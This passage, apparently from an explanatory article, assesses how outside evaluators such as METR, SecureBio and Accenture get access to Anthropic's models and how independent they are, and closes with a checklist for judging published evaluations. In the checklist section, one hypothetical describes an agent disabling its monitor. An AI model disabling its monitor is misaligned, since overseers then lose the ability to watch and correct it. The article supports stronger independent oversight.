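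Even so, the arrangement doesn't fully satisfy the Forum's conditions. Customer data is off limits, which the Forum accepts, but so are legally privileged documents and the model's architecture. Keeping lawyers' advice private is understandable, since Anthropic could lose legal privilege by sharing it. Withholding the architecture is more serious because the architecture can affect whether a model has to write its reasoning in text that people can read. If METR's conclusions rely on the chain of thought, its report should explain how it dealt with the missing information about the architecture.

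METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier.** Evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report on these terms.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. They can publicly challenge any redactions.
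- **Third tier.** Evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

A statement that outsiders reviewed Anthropic's models could refer to very different kinds of work. SecureBio's review may be excellent, but readers can't be sure that Anthropic would have let SecureBio publish a negative verdict. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

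Accenture's role shows how a developer can grant good access to an evaluator with weak independence. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the AI business Faculty leading the work, and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since becoming partners in December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that this relationship matters because the Forum's letter rules out other significant business between evaluators and developers. Accenture could lose much more than one evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. Readers should therefore give great weight to any serious fault it reports, because reporting one would go against its commercial interest, and much less weight to a favourable report.

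Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is helpful on access but misleading on authority, because METR's researchers are at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. Krell adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and have decades of examined procedures behind them.

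Of the arrangements so far, METR's at Anthropic is the best model for another company to copy. It gives outsiders broad access and lets them reach unwelcome conclusions and tell readers what is missing. Anthropic still decides what to do with the findings.

### Questions to ask of a published evaluation

Readers should look more closely at what an evaluator had access to when she reports no problem than when she reports one. Her finding that an agent disabled its monitor can stand even if she saw only ten transcripts, all chosen by the developer. But the strength of a report that no agent ever did so depends heavily on how many transcripts she saw and who chose them.

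| Question | Answers that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| What claim did the evaluator test, and who worded it? | A general "safety review", or only claims that the developer chose |
| Which model, safeguards and dates does the result cover? | An early checkpoint, with no account of what changed before release |
| Could the developer's own risk researchers see more? | Yes, and the report gives no reasons |
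| Who selected the records? | The developer did, and nobody checked for gaps |
| How much did the evaluator actually examine? | The report describes access but gives no numbers of runs, transcripts or interviews |
| Would the method have found the problem if it existed? | Nobody tried it on known cases |
| Who chose and paid the evaluator, and what other business do they have together? | The developer did both, and other contracts depend on the relationship |
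| Who controlled the text? | The developer could block publication, or the evaluator couldn't mention redactions |
| What couldn't the evaluator assess? | The report lists no limits |
| What did the developer change as a result? | It welcomed the findings but named no repair, date or retest |
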